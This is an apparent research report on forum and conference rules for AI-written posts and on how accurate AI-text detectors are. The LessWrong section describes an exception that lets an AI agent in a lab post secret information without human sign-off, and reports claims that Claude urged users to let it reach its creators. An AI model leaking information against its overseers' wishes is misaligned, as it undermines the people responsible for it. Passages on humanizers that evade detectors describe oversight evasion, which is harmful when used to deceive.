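Nanda, who dictates posts and has Gemini turn them into prose, objected that the rule put very different kinds of AI help under one label. Nanda expected readers to take that label to mean "this is LLM slop which you should ignore", and would have broken the rule or published elsewhere if the moderators had insisted on the label for several of Nanda's widely read posts.

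Nanda proposed a tag with several levels of AI involvement. A moderator replied that a post tagged as half machine-written would still fail as testimony. LessWrong authors often write sentences like "I was surprised by X", and readers of such a post couldn't tell whether the author had really been surprised. Nanda then suggested a declaration that the author stood by the content as much as if they had written it unaided. The moderators agreed this was roughly their own standard, but they didn't trust authors to apply it. Newcomers submitted slop with such declarations every day, and one moderator thought many high-karma users (those whose posts and comments have earned a lot of votes) misjudged it too, though less often. An author who was unsure could message the team before publishing to ask for permission to skip the block.

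When the moderators cleared Nanda's own posts, they treated tidying up dictation as a separate case that they hadn't had in mind when they wrote the rule. They also noted that all four posts Nanda linked scored zero on the detector. Nanda was content with this but asked for clearer wording.

The exchange shows a mismatch between the rule's purpose and how it works. The rule is meant to let readers hear what the author thinks, but the moderators judged posts largely by whether the text set off the detector or read like a model's work. A post whose idea and argument both came from a model will pass if the author disguises the style well enough, and a clumsily machine-edited post will fail even if the author means every word. This test is close to the old ban on stock AI style, although the software now applies it to everyone.

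One moderator would have preferred a stricter policy. An author who posts implies that each sentence is interesting and worth a reader's time, and this moderator worried more about that claim being false than about false "I" statements. The concern applies to accurate padding, which the testimony argument handles poorly. The moderator thought it was a mistake for more than three-quarters of LessWrong's users to give a model a large part in their writing, and would trust those who had written, or obviously could write, several posts with over 100 karma to do so.

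The dissenting moderator wanted the blocks to look like quotations, so that skimming readers would not mistake them for the author's own text. A colleague had designed them to show that a good post can contain a lot of machine writing. The dissenter accepted Nanda's method because it begins and ends with a lot of human work, and cited advice from Justis Mills in *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* (2026). Mills, who edits drafts for LessWrong authors, recommends asking Claude to find sources and check facts, then treating those sources as if an intern had found them on their first day. But Mills argues that an author whose thinking is clear can and should write the text themselves.

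### Posts by AI agents

The March 2025 policy's rules on AI agents are still in force. An agent may write and submit text, but only in collaboration with a person who puts substantial thought and time into the content and vouches for it. The main author must be an existing human account. LessWrong therefore has someone to hold responsible, whereas Wikipedia's editors had no such person in the case of TomWikiAssist.

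*Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* makes one exception that, in effect, offers a channel to a whistleblowing AI inside a laboratory. An agent may post without a human collaborator if it has information that is not widely known and a thought-through belief that publishing it would substantially improve the chances of a good future for humanity, "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret". The exception is more likely to apply to an agent that exists in a single copy, has capabilities at or beyond what experts think possible, and is unknown to the public.

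Moderators would find it hard to recognise a model that was really trying to get a message out. Raemon describes two new users who wrote in the same week that Claude had told them it was very important that it talk to its creators. Raemon was fairly confident that this was role-play, but could imagine a gradual transition to real attempts. A model bringing up its creators in a conversation about AI consciousness is weak evidence of anything. Raemon would take it much more seriously if the user had only asked for help with a web app.

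### How posts reach the Alignment Forum

Everything on the Alignment Forum is also on LessWrong. Alignment Forum members can post to both directly, while anyone else posts on LessWrong, where a member or moderator may promote the post to the Alignment Forum. In an older discussion, Oliver Habryka, who leads the LessWrong team, compared membership to sitting on a conference committee and said that the team almost never gave it to people without a long record of good alignment research. A researcher complained that outsiders could only wait and hope. Habryka advised anyone whose post had not been promoted within a day to message the team, who would give a yes or no within 24 hours. They would not explain every refusal, because that alone would occupy two or three full-time staff.

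LessWrong's rules on machine writing apply automatically to the Alignment Forum. An outsider's machine-written post has to get past the detector and LessWrong's moderators, then impress someone who knows the field, so few bad ones are likely to get through. Members' posts go up without prior human review, so until March 2026 little prevented members from publishing unlabelled machine text. The detector now checks their posts too, but it cannot assess the quality of an argument.

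Promotion also lets the Alignment Forum be stricter than LessWrong without silencing anyone. If members decline to promote a post because they can't tell whether its author understands the argument, it stays on LessWrong, where readers can vote on it and question the author. But the author may never find out why it wasn't promoted. Another drawback of sharing a site is that any change to LessWrong's threshold also changes what alignment researchers can post. The moderators set that threshold after months of looking at what the whole site receives.

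### The EA Forum tries disclosure

Tremlett and Francis describe the EA Forum's approach as a "liberal" middle course. They rejected a ban because some writers find models very helpful and some readers don't mind the results. They also doubted that votes alone could deal with polished but empty posts. The rule in force by May 2026 required authors to disclose model-written text at the top of the post.

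Readers soon complained about the notices. One argued that the opening line should interest people and that authors should be free to put the disclosure lower down. The moderators replied that the notice was there for readers' benefit, because someone who learned halfway through that a model had written the post would already have wasted time on it. They acknowledged that it was also meant to slightly discourage people from using AI for final drafting.

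That second purpose may have helped undermine the first. Only authors who disclose bear the burden, so dishonest ones escape it. The needless notices mentioned in the opening section apparently came from authors alarmed by the default warning box. Other authors opened low-effort generated posts by claiming to have substantially edited and endorsed the text. LessWrong's moderators had seen the same claim from newcomers, and on both sites those most willing to vouch for a machine-written post included many who had barely worked on it.

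Tremlett and Francis give no counts, and their evidence of under-disclosure depends on the accuracy of Pangram, the detector the moderators had been using to decide which posts needed a notice. They found it "remarkably accurate". Over-disclosure is easier to establish, since authors have little reason to lie when they admit to using AI.

Since 3 July 2026 the site has scanned every post and given it one of four results: no label, "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written". The moderators chose broad bands to avoid relying on exact scores, and set the boundaries so that some posts with a little machine text get no label. The site doesn't label comments or quick takes (short, informal posts), though the moderators would like authors to disclose AI use in them. An author who disagrees with a label can email the moderators or report their own post.

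Authors can see their label before publishing if they save a draft and wait a few seconds. This lets honest writers contest mistakes early, but it also lets others reword generated posts until the label disappears.

The label records how much of the wording is machine-written, but the moderators still have to judge whether the post is worth reading. For example, they recommend using a model to turn spoken thoughts into bullet points, then an essay, then bullet points again, and so on, if the post "turns out good". They discourage giving a model an outline and publishing the result unedited, if "the post is bad". Because this advice depends on how good the finished post is, it is of limited use to an author deciding how to work. Bad posts go to the author's personal blog, and the moderators say that wholly generated posts are overwhelmingly likely to be bad.

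### Should the EA Forum delete wholly generated posts?

By the autumn some readers wanted the moderators to go further. One daily reader complained that the page listing all new posts had become an "onslaught" of 15 to 20 a day, mostly long pieces by brand-new accounts with a single upvote. The reader wanted to give newcomers a chance, but usually found a wholly generated post with no apparent human thought behind it, and suspected that bots that had signed up by themselves wrote some of them. Pangram had already flagged many of these posts. The reader asked the moderators to delete them, or at least to show the label on the list so people could skip them without opening them.

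Brad West, who had earlier objected to drawing the line at drafting, asked for examples. The reader supplied some from that day. West skimmed them and found a point in each, such as a proposal for directing resources to vulnerable widows, and argued that calling them AI-generated did not show that they lacked merit. West also described working more than 60 hours a week and writing slowly, and so often having to choose between developing an idea with a chatbot and never publishing it. After six years or more in the community, West felt increasingly alienated by a view that seemed censorious and prejudiced.

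Vasco Grilo agreed with West that votes were enough. Grilo argued that a post that is hard to assess will get little karma, so few people will see it, and that anyone short of time can ask a model to pick out the posts worth reading. Another commenter saw value in telling people why their ideas were mistaken, because otherwise they would keep believing them.

Votes work less well than Grilo suggests for new posts, because somebody has to read a post before its karma means anything, and the people who do this are the ones the complaint was about. When a newcomer thanked the daily reader for giving new users a chance, the reader replied that this was why the rules should be stricter, since generated posts were drowning out the newcomers' own. Another commenter suggested posting interesting ideas as quick takes and letting readers ask a model for a longer version if they wanted one.

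The head of the team that runs the forum was unwilling to adopt a rule that machine-written posts are bad. Two authors had recently spoken their detailed thoughts on animal welfare technology to a model, which turned them into a post that the team's head considered high-quality. Without the model, they might never have written it. The team would continue to move poor posts off the front page case by case.

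That example is a good argument against deleting posts because of a label, since a label can't distinguish two experts' dictated thoughts from the output of a one-line prompt. But it doesn't count against the daily reader's smaller request to show the label in the list of posts. Readers who avoid machine writing could then skip those posts, West could go on publishing, and nobody would have to decide which posts to delete. Some good posts would lose readers. That can already happen when someone opens a post and sees the label, though by then the reader has at least had a chance to see the first paragraph.

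## How reliable are AI-text detectors, and can a score justify a rejection?

The EA Forum's labels and LessWrong's automatic rejections both rely on detector scores. If a score is wrong, an EA Forum author loses some readers, and a LessWrong author has to ask the moderators to look again. In 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS position paper track used scores to reject 178 papers and gave authors no ordinary right of appeal. Whether that was fair depends on how often detectors make mistakes and on what readers can conclude about a paper from a correct score.

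### How a detector scores a paper

Developers build most current detectors by training a model on examples of human and machine writing. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, built several this way. They took about 4,000 abstracts that the journal PNAS had published before ChatGPT, had language models reduce each one to its key points and rewrite it from those points, and trained a small model to tell the two versions apart. Then they ran it on human abstracts that weren't in its training data and set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. Every detector needs a threshold, and a higher one means fewer false accusations but lets more machine text through.

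Pangram, the detector NeurIPS used, divides a long document into windows of about 250 to 350 words. It estimates the probability that each window contains machine-written text and flags the window if that probability exceeds 0.75. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags (NeurIPS, 2026).

A 9,000-word paper has about 30 windows, so it scores 90% if Pangram flags 27 of them. A model may have written less than 90% of the words, because a window can cross the threshold when a model wrote only part of it. When NeurIPS had a model complete human passages, Pangram never flagged one in which the model's share was 20% or less. A paper could therefore score 100% if a model wrote half of every paragraph, and zero if it wrote one sentence in every six.

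The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, complains that dozens of attempts to mix human and machine writing all scored either 100% human or 100% AI. This may be partly because a text that fits in one window can't get an intermediate score. The NeurIPS papers did get plenty of intermediate scores. Still, the score is a poor measure of how much a model wrote, even though it is given as a percentage.

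### From a false positive rate to a wrong accusation

Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts, 100 of them written by models, and its detector catches 90% of the machine-written posts, or 90 posts. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9 of the 900 human posts, so people wrote one in eleven of the flagged posts. If the rate is 0.1%, it flags about one human post, which is about 1% of all flagged posts.

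In general, if models wrote a share *p* of the posts, and the detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of flags that are wrong is

*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*].

Whether a flag is likely to be right depends on the share of posts written by models as much as on the quality of the detector. If models wrote 10 of 1,000 posts, a detector that catches 90% of machine-written posts and has a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 of those 10 and about 10 human posts, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, used this argument against a competitor whose false positive rate they put at 9.24%.

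The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector flags, but it is easily confused with the chance that a flagged text is human. VeryFinePrint (2026), in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, describes using Pangram to moderate a community of romance readers, and explains Pangram's advertised false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 as meaning that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. That chance also depends on how many posts are machine-written. It would be about 1 in 1,000 on the forum above, and about 1 in 10 on a site where models wrote only one post in 1,000.

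The more texts a person submits, the more likely a detector is to wrongly flag at least one. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that detectors wrongly flagged a larger share of applicants than of essays, because each applicant submitted several. A forum member who writes 50 posts a year would have a 39% chance of at least one wrong flag at a false positive rate of 1%, and a 1% chance at a rate of 0.02%. These figures assume that errors are independent. If they instead cluster on a few people, those members face a much higher risk and most others a lower one.

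### How often do detectors flag human writing?

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) is the most detailed independent audit. Jabarian and Imas collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, novels and CVs, and had four language models write a counterpart to each. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre. For GPTZero, a commercial detector, the rate stayed at or below 1% on medium and long passages and reached 2.4% on product reviews. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the passages at a threshold of 0.5. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the threshold for each genre to balance false flags against missed machine text, Pangram's highest false-flag rate was 0.75%, on restaurant reviews.

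Four audits from 2026 included similar checks of Pangram. Nakajima and Mizuno used abstracts from PNAS. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, by Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, used abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. *Synthetic Sources?* used a standard set of human texts, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran the newer Pangram 4 on old web pages.

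| Audit | Human texts | Wrongly flagged by Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages | 0 |
| Karr and colleagues | 306 abstracts | 0 |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 texts | 0 |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts | 1 |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 2 |

Finding no false positives is weaker evidence when the sample is small. If a detector flags none of *n* human texts, its true false positive rate is probably below 3/*n*, so 200 texts can only rule out rates above about 1.5%. The two largest samples suggest a rate well below 0.1% on ordinary published prose.

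All these texts are old, because only old texts are certain to be human-written. Pangram's developers may have trained it on some of them, in which case its results on them may reflect memorization. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found that both Pangram and GPTZero had very low false positive rates on essays submitted before ChatGPT. This is reassuring because applicants rarely publish their essays, so developers are less likely to have trained the detectors on them.

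The other problem is that people may write differently now, since someone who reads chatbot prose all day can pick up its habits. This is hard to test because nobody knows which recent texts are free of AI. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 15% of abstracts from 2023–25, with a rate of 27% in theology but only 2% in chemistry. A bias against essay-like prose doesn't explain this difference, because Pangram flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in theology and political science. The recent flags must therefore come from AI use, a change in how people write, or both.

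These low rates also apply only to texts that a detector labels outright as AI-generated. In the admissions study, Pangram's false positive rate was much higher when "mixed" labels also counted as positives. GPTZero's rate rose only slightly with this change, but about tenfold when less confident verdicts counted too. The EA Forum's "Partly AI-written" label therefore probably deserves less trust than its "~Entirely AI Written" label.

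### Non-native writers and polished drafts

Detectors got much of their bad reputation from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. On average, the seven detectors they tested wrongly flagged as machine-written more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers, but very few essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors then measured how predictable the words were, and learners with a small vocabulary tend to choose predictable words.

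Current detectors work differently from earlier ones, and the later evidence is better but thin. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) reports that the blogger Cremieux ran Pangram on 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* had published before 2024, and it flagged none. This counts against the claim that careful, formal African English sets off the detector. But people who publish articles usually write English far better than people sitting a language exam, so the test is weak evidence about whether Pangram wrongly flags learners' writing.

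Non-native writers are now more likely to be flagged because they used a model to improve their English. Karr and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of 642 published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%.

Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the forum's rule. The prompt asked the model to rewrite the abstract with at least some changes, and did not limit it to fixing grammar. Stack Overflow bans such rewriting, and LessWrong would probably require a label for it. A forum that wants to know whose wording it is publishing can therefore count most of these flags as correct, but they are nearly useless to a forum that wants to know who did the thinking. Pangram also flagged 97% of the abstracts that the model wrote from the article alone, so its result was often the same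 whether the model had polished an author's abstract or written a new one.

### What detectors miss

Nakajima and Mizuno also measured how often Pangram misses machine-written text. They sent it 400 abstracts rewritten by each of 23 models, and counted a miss only when it labelled the abstract fully human. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the newest model in the test. An abstract fills only one window, so Pangram might miss a smaller share of whole papers.

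In experiments with their own detectors, Nakajima and Mizuno found that newer models were not consistently harder to detect. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier models usually worked on its next one, but they caught only 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Both models differed in vocabulary from their predecessors more than usual. Nakajima and Mizuno measured this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts use every word equally often and 1 when they share no words. The greater the divergence between two models, the worse a detector trained on one tended to do on the other (a rank correlation of −0.85).

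Retraining did not fully solve the problem. A set of 23 detectors, one for each model, caught nearly all machine text when a flag from any one of them counted, but it also flagged 12% of the human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts, but missed a third of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer.

A forum therefore can't treat a fall in flagged posts as proof that members are writing more by hand. If every author who used GPT-5 switched to Muse-Glimmer, Pangram's flags would fall by more than three-quarters on these figures, even though no one would be writing more by hand. Pangram retired the tested version on 30 September 2026, so its current miss rates may be quite different. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* reports that Pangram 4 caught 71% of the non-English machine text in one benchmark.

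People can also disguise machine text with a "humanizer", software that rewrites it to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still caught nearly all long passages rewritten by a humanizer called StealthGPT. A year later, Karr and colleagues found that Pangram caught fewer than 4% of abstracts rewritten by another, Undetectable AI. They did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their meaning. Even so, an honest author who asks a model for better prose is now far more likely to be flagged than a cheat who pays for a good humanizer.

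*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) gives an idea of how much machine text gets through when two detectors must agree, as ICLR required for reviews. It compared Pangram with GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. The two disagreed on 118, and in 108 of those only Pangram flagged the article as AI. GPTZero probably missed machine text in most of these 108, since it misses a good deal and Pangram rarely flags human text.

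### Short texts

Short texts give detectors less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that, on passages of fewer than 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. It also missed two-ninths of the very short news items written by one model, though that figure seems to rest on only nine items. The Reuters Institute shows a short passage that Pangram rated as 100% AI-generated "with low confidence". A moderator who records only the percentage would omit that qualification.

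Most forum comments are short, so the EA Forum has a good technical reason to leave them unlabelled. On LessWrong, a one-paragraph comment that scores 100% is much weaker evidence than a 3,000-word post with the same score.

### Can experienced readers do better?

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to judge 300 articles, half of them written by language models. Four readers who seldom used models, or never used them for writing, did no better than chance on the first 60 articles. They caught 57% of the machine-written articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human-written ones, and were confident in their answers.

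Five people who often wrote with models did far better. Their majority vote was wrong about only one of 300 articles, even though some had been paraphrased or disguised. They had no training or feedback, and looked for overused words, formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. Moderators who write with models themselves may therefore be better judges than their lack of feedback would suggest.

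But usually only one moderator looks at a forum post, and the individual readers were less reliable than the group. One of the five caught only 17% of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the disguised ones. Another wrongly accused 30% of the human authors in one round. All the articles were professional English non-fiction of under 1,000 words, which is easier material than a long, technical post by an amateur. The readers also cost $2 each per article, so a panel of five for the EA Forum's 15 to 20 new posts a day would cost up to $200 a day.

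Pangram caught machine text about as well as the panel did, but it wrongly flagged three or four of the 150 human-written articles, depending on the version, while the panel flagged none. A panel can also explain its verdict, so an accused author can dispute its reasoning. Panels make more sense for the few cases where somebody could lose a publication than for every new post.

### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

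NeurIPS required position papers for its 2026 meeting to be "substantially written by human authors". Authors could use AI in their research, but they could use it on the text only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. They had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

The track's chairs thought that AI writing brought little benefit in argumentative work. They thought a model's text was often slick but could differ from what the authors meant, leaving reviewers to check it. They accepted that an author might use a model only to rephrase their own ideas and verify every line. But reviewers can't tell when an author has done this, and the chairs no longer thought declarations were enough because so many papers appeared to break the rule.

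The chairs scanned 969 submissions with Pangram, under an agreement that it would keep no data. With the usual windows, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%. The chairs found this surprisingly high and chose FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, as a control because its papers resemble position papers. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 scored 50% or higher. In another NeurIPS track in 2026, 2.1% of a sample of papers scored 100%.

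The control makes it very unlikely that the detector was just reacting to the genre. By the 3/*n* rule, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or 18 papers in 969, but the larger audits suggest that at most one or two authors who used no AI would get such a score. It is harder to tell how many authors had used AI only for editing that the rule allowed.

Pangram can flag a 300-word window when a model wrote only part of it, so the chairs tried windows of about 100 and 50 words. On ten position papers generated by ChatGPT, the average score fell from 100% with the usual windows to 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows. The chairs chose the 100-word windows, and the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Some of that fall came from the shorter windows making Pangram less sensitive, since three of the ten generated papers also dropped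 below 90%.

Next, the chairs tested Pangram on twelve kinds of AI use, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and one 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT papers. The uses ranged from proofreading to writing a passage from a one-sentence plan. The chairs considered heavy line editing and translation borderline. Pangram flagged the clear violations and none of the permissible uses.

Ten passages are too few to settle the matter. Even if Pangram flagged one permissible edit in five on average, it would have an 11% chance of flagging none in ten. The result is also hard to reconcile with Karr and colleagues' finding that asking a model for better prose, which resembles heavy line editing, produced flags at least 64% of the time. The models, prompts, passage lengths and detector versions all differed, so either result might better reflect what authors did. Averaging over many windows doesn't help much, because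 an author who polishes one paragraph with a model probably polishes the rest too.

The chairs then applied these thresholds:

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | At least 0.9 | None | 77 |
| Rejected without ordinary appeal | At least 0.8 | An author had several solo-authored papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or another rejected paper | 79 |
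| Rejected without ordinary appeal | At least 0.5 | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 |
| Asked for evidence | From 0.8 to below 0.9 | None | 123 |

The published figures for how many papers scored 0.9 or more may be inconsistent. The 12.7% from the window test comes to about 123 papers, but the first row has only 77. The other 46 may be in the next two rows, which have no upper score limit. For example, a paper that scored 0.95 and had an author with another rejected paper would fit in either of the first two rows. But 123 is also the number of papers in the band from 0.8 to 0.9. It would be quite a coincidence if both bands held the same number, so one figure may be a copying error. The count matters to authors because only those with scores on one side of 0.9 got a chance to respond.

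The thresholds were lenient in that the chairs took no action against roughly half of the 600 or so papers that scored at least 0.5 with 100-word windows.

### Calibration and circularity

A rejected author could fairly object that the chairs never calibrated the rule they applied. They checked whole human-written papers with the usual windows, and checked permitted editing on ten short passages. They called their thresholds conservative but gave no false positive rate for any of them. Jabarian and Imas recommend instead that an organisation first decide what rate of false accusations it can accept, such as 0.5%, and then find the threshold that achieves that rate on its own kind of text.

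Some of the reasoning was also circular. The chairs treated another rejected paper by the same author as further evidence, though the detector may have been the reason for that rejection too. If Pangram misclassifies someone's style, it will probably misclassify both papers. Similarly, a declaration of no AI use suggests dishonesty only if the score is right. An author who wrote every word and truthfully said so could have a paper rejected at a score of 0.5, while one who admitted to some AI use could avoid rejection at 0.79.

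The FAccT result suggests that few, if any, of the 22 papers in the third row belonged to such honest authors. But the chairs could have heard 22 appeals without much trouble, since they had already offered to consider 123.

Those 123 sets of authors had until 15 June to supply a provenance record. The chairs wanted a link to a version history that marked the paper before AI editing, just after the heaviest AI editing, and in its final form. Authors also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked them afterwards. This was the right kind of evidence because it bears on who developed the argument. But an author who had used no AI would have no "before" and "after" to mark, and one who had written offline might have no history at all. The published rule had not told authors to keep a version history, though the chairs said they might consider equivalents.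 NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many authors succeeded.

The chairs argued that authors who use AI heavily should document it, and that the research community should not bear the burden of drawing finer distinctions. This is fair if authors know about the requirement before they start writing. The chairs expect such records to become standard in future years, which would strengthen their argument.

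### What even a perfect detector leaves open

In *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?*, Jessica Hullman (2026) uses a simple model to analyse the NeurIPS decision. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing, Type B authors let AI do much of both, and Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up. Suppose an organiser wants to reject only Type B. If *P* is the chance that a flagged paper is Type B, the expected harm of letting it through is *P* times the harm of letting in a bad paper, and the expected harm of rejecting it is (1 − *P*) times the harm of losing an acceptable one. If losing an acceptable paper is twice as bad as letting in a bad one, the organiser should reject only when *P* is above 2/3.

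An accurate detector flags Types B and C and almost none of Type A, so *P* is Type B's share of B and C combined. With 40% of authors in Type B and 20% in Type C, *P* is 2/3 and the decision could go either way. If Type C rises to 25% and Type A falls to 35%, *P* drops to 62% and the organiser should not reject on the flag alone. Hullman stresses that these proportions are guesses. A better detector would not change the answer, because the uncertainty is about how many authors belong to each type.

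NeurIPS avoided this problem by banning Type C as well, so a high score was good evidence that a paper had broken the rule, whoever had supplied the ideas. But some of the 178 rejected papers may have been careful work by people who thought hard and wrote with a model. Hullman doubts that discouraging such work is currently as harmful as having reviewers read many more questionable papers. An alignment forum might weigh these harms differently if many of its members dictate their posts to a model, as Neel Nanda does.

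### Which decisions can a score support alone?

A low Pangram score is weak evidence that a person wrote a text. Pangram misses machine-written text often enough, and such text is easy enough to disguise, that a moderator should never treat even a score of zero as proof of human writing.

A high score on a long text can support decisions that are easy to reverse. A forum can reasonably use it to put a post at the back of the queue, attach a label that the author can challenge, or ask how the post was written, and a reader can reasonably use it to decide what to read. *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, a pledge hosted on Hullman's website, asks reviewers to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. It also states that it does not suggest using evidence of AI text alone to accept or reject papers.

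A score alone can justify a rejection only if the rule concerns wording and authors know it in advance. The text should also be long, and the score should be close to the maximum and come from a detector version recently tested on that kind of writing. Even then, a person should review the case if the author objects. The 77 NeurIPS papers with scores of at least 0.9 met most of these conditions, and very likely nearly all of them broke the rule. Denying those authors an appeal was still a mistake, because it removed the only easy way to find the exceptions.

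A detector score, however high, is not enough to justify a suspension, a public accusation or a finding of dishonesty, because these depend on what a particular person did and knew. In *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026), Emily Bender discusses the gap between a system's measured accuracy and its output on one particular text. A detector that is wrong once in 5,000 abstracts is an excellent filter, but whoever wrote that one abstract needs a way to show what happened, such as drafts, notes or a conversation about the argument.

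## Do authors disclose AI use, and what does disclosure do to trust?

Moderators would need detectors much less if authors reliably reported how they had used AI. Most leading journals now require this, but few authors comply. Experiments suggest that this is partly because people often trust someone less for admitting they used AI.

### How many authors disclose?

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the largest comparison of declared and actual AI use. Of the 5,114 leading journals whose policies it examined, 3,556 required disclosure and only 27 banned AI. The study also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023 for a statement that a model had helped with the writing. Only 76 papers, about 0.1%, had one. The rate was rising but had reached only 0.43% by early 2025.

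To estimate actual use, He and Bu applied the adjective-counting method that Elazar and Antoniak used on arXiv papers. They estimated that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every paper that disclosed it, which implies that roughly 17% of papers involved AI. The method can overestimate, but even if its error were as large as it was for older arXiv reviews (13.1%), the corrected figure would be about 5%, or 11 papers for every disclosure.

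He and Bu's count of disclosures has a bigger weakness. They looked in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals collect the information in a submission form or cover letter, which readers never see.

The medical publisher JAMA Network asks all authors about AI use when they submit a paper. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that authors declared it for 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts, with the rate rising from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. At one of the publisher's journals, *JAMA Network Open*, the rate was 4.1%. But *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15 of 7,251 articles in that journal (0.2%) acknowledged a model's help with the writing. This gap is partly because the second study included articles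 from before ChatGPT and left out uses such as coding. Even so, some authors probably told the editors about AI use that their published articles didn't mention.

Wolfrath and colleagues also ran a detector, Originality.AI, on the articles. It flagged 195, and the authors of only six of these (3.1%) had disclosed AI use. The detector made mistakes in both directions. It had flagged up to 2.2% of articles a month before generative AI became popular, and it missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors did disclose, perhaps because they had used AI only lightly. If it catches 40% of AI use and never flags human writing, about 3% of the authors who used AI disclosed it. If it wrongly flags 2% of human articles, most of the 195 flags are mistakes and the disclosure rate is about 11%. Most users stayed silent in either case. (JAMA Network has since updated its guidance on when and how to disclose,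 as NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports.)

Detector error matters much less in the American Association for Cancer Research's scan of submissions to its ten journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale report that the detector flagged 2,749 of 11,959 abstracts from 2024, or 23%. It flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so about 20 of the 2024 flags are likely to be wrong. The publisher required disclosure, but fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, according to a *Nature* report quoted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*. If the detector missed any AI use, the true disclosure rate would be even lower. The detector could not separate translation or editing from full generation, so many authors who did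 not disclose may have thought their use too minor to report.

The BMJ Group, another medical publisher, made disclosure mandatory in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found that 5.7% of the next 25,114 submissions declared AI use. The paper compares this with surveys in which 50–76% of researchers said they used AI. That comparison overstates how many authors fail to disclose, because researchers who use AI may not have used it on the paper they submitted.

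Computer scientists disclose far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports disclosure statements in 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a computational linguistics conference. Evidently, many authors will disclose AI use where it is common and the venue plainly asks them to.

However, many of these statements gave readers little information. Almost all of those at ICLR mentioned editing, which the 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought authors rarely needed to disclose. One statement, which said the authors had used a model only to polish the language, appeared word for word in 95 submissions. Overlap in authorship did not account for the repetition, and Pangram classified the statement as AI-generated.

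*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examines 160 of the AI-use statements that ICLR requires for 2027. None reported using no AI, and 24 described a model doing research work largely on its own. Others were vague. An author who writes that AI helped to "assist with writing this paper" might mean that it corrected the punctuation or that it supplied the argument. A venue can therefore collect a statement from every author and still not learn much about what the AI did.

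### Do people trust those who disclose less?

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. The participants judged people or firms that had used AI for work such as grading, job applications or advertising. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

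Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) also reports that a positive view of technology reduced the effect only slightly. Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use, for example with a detector.

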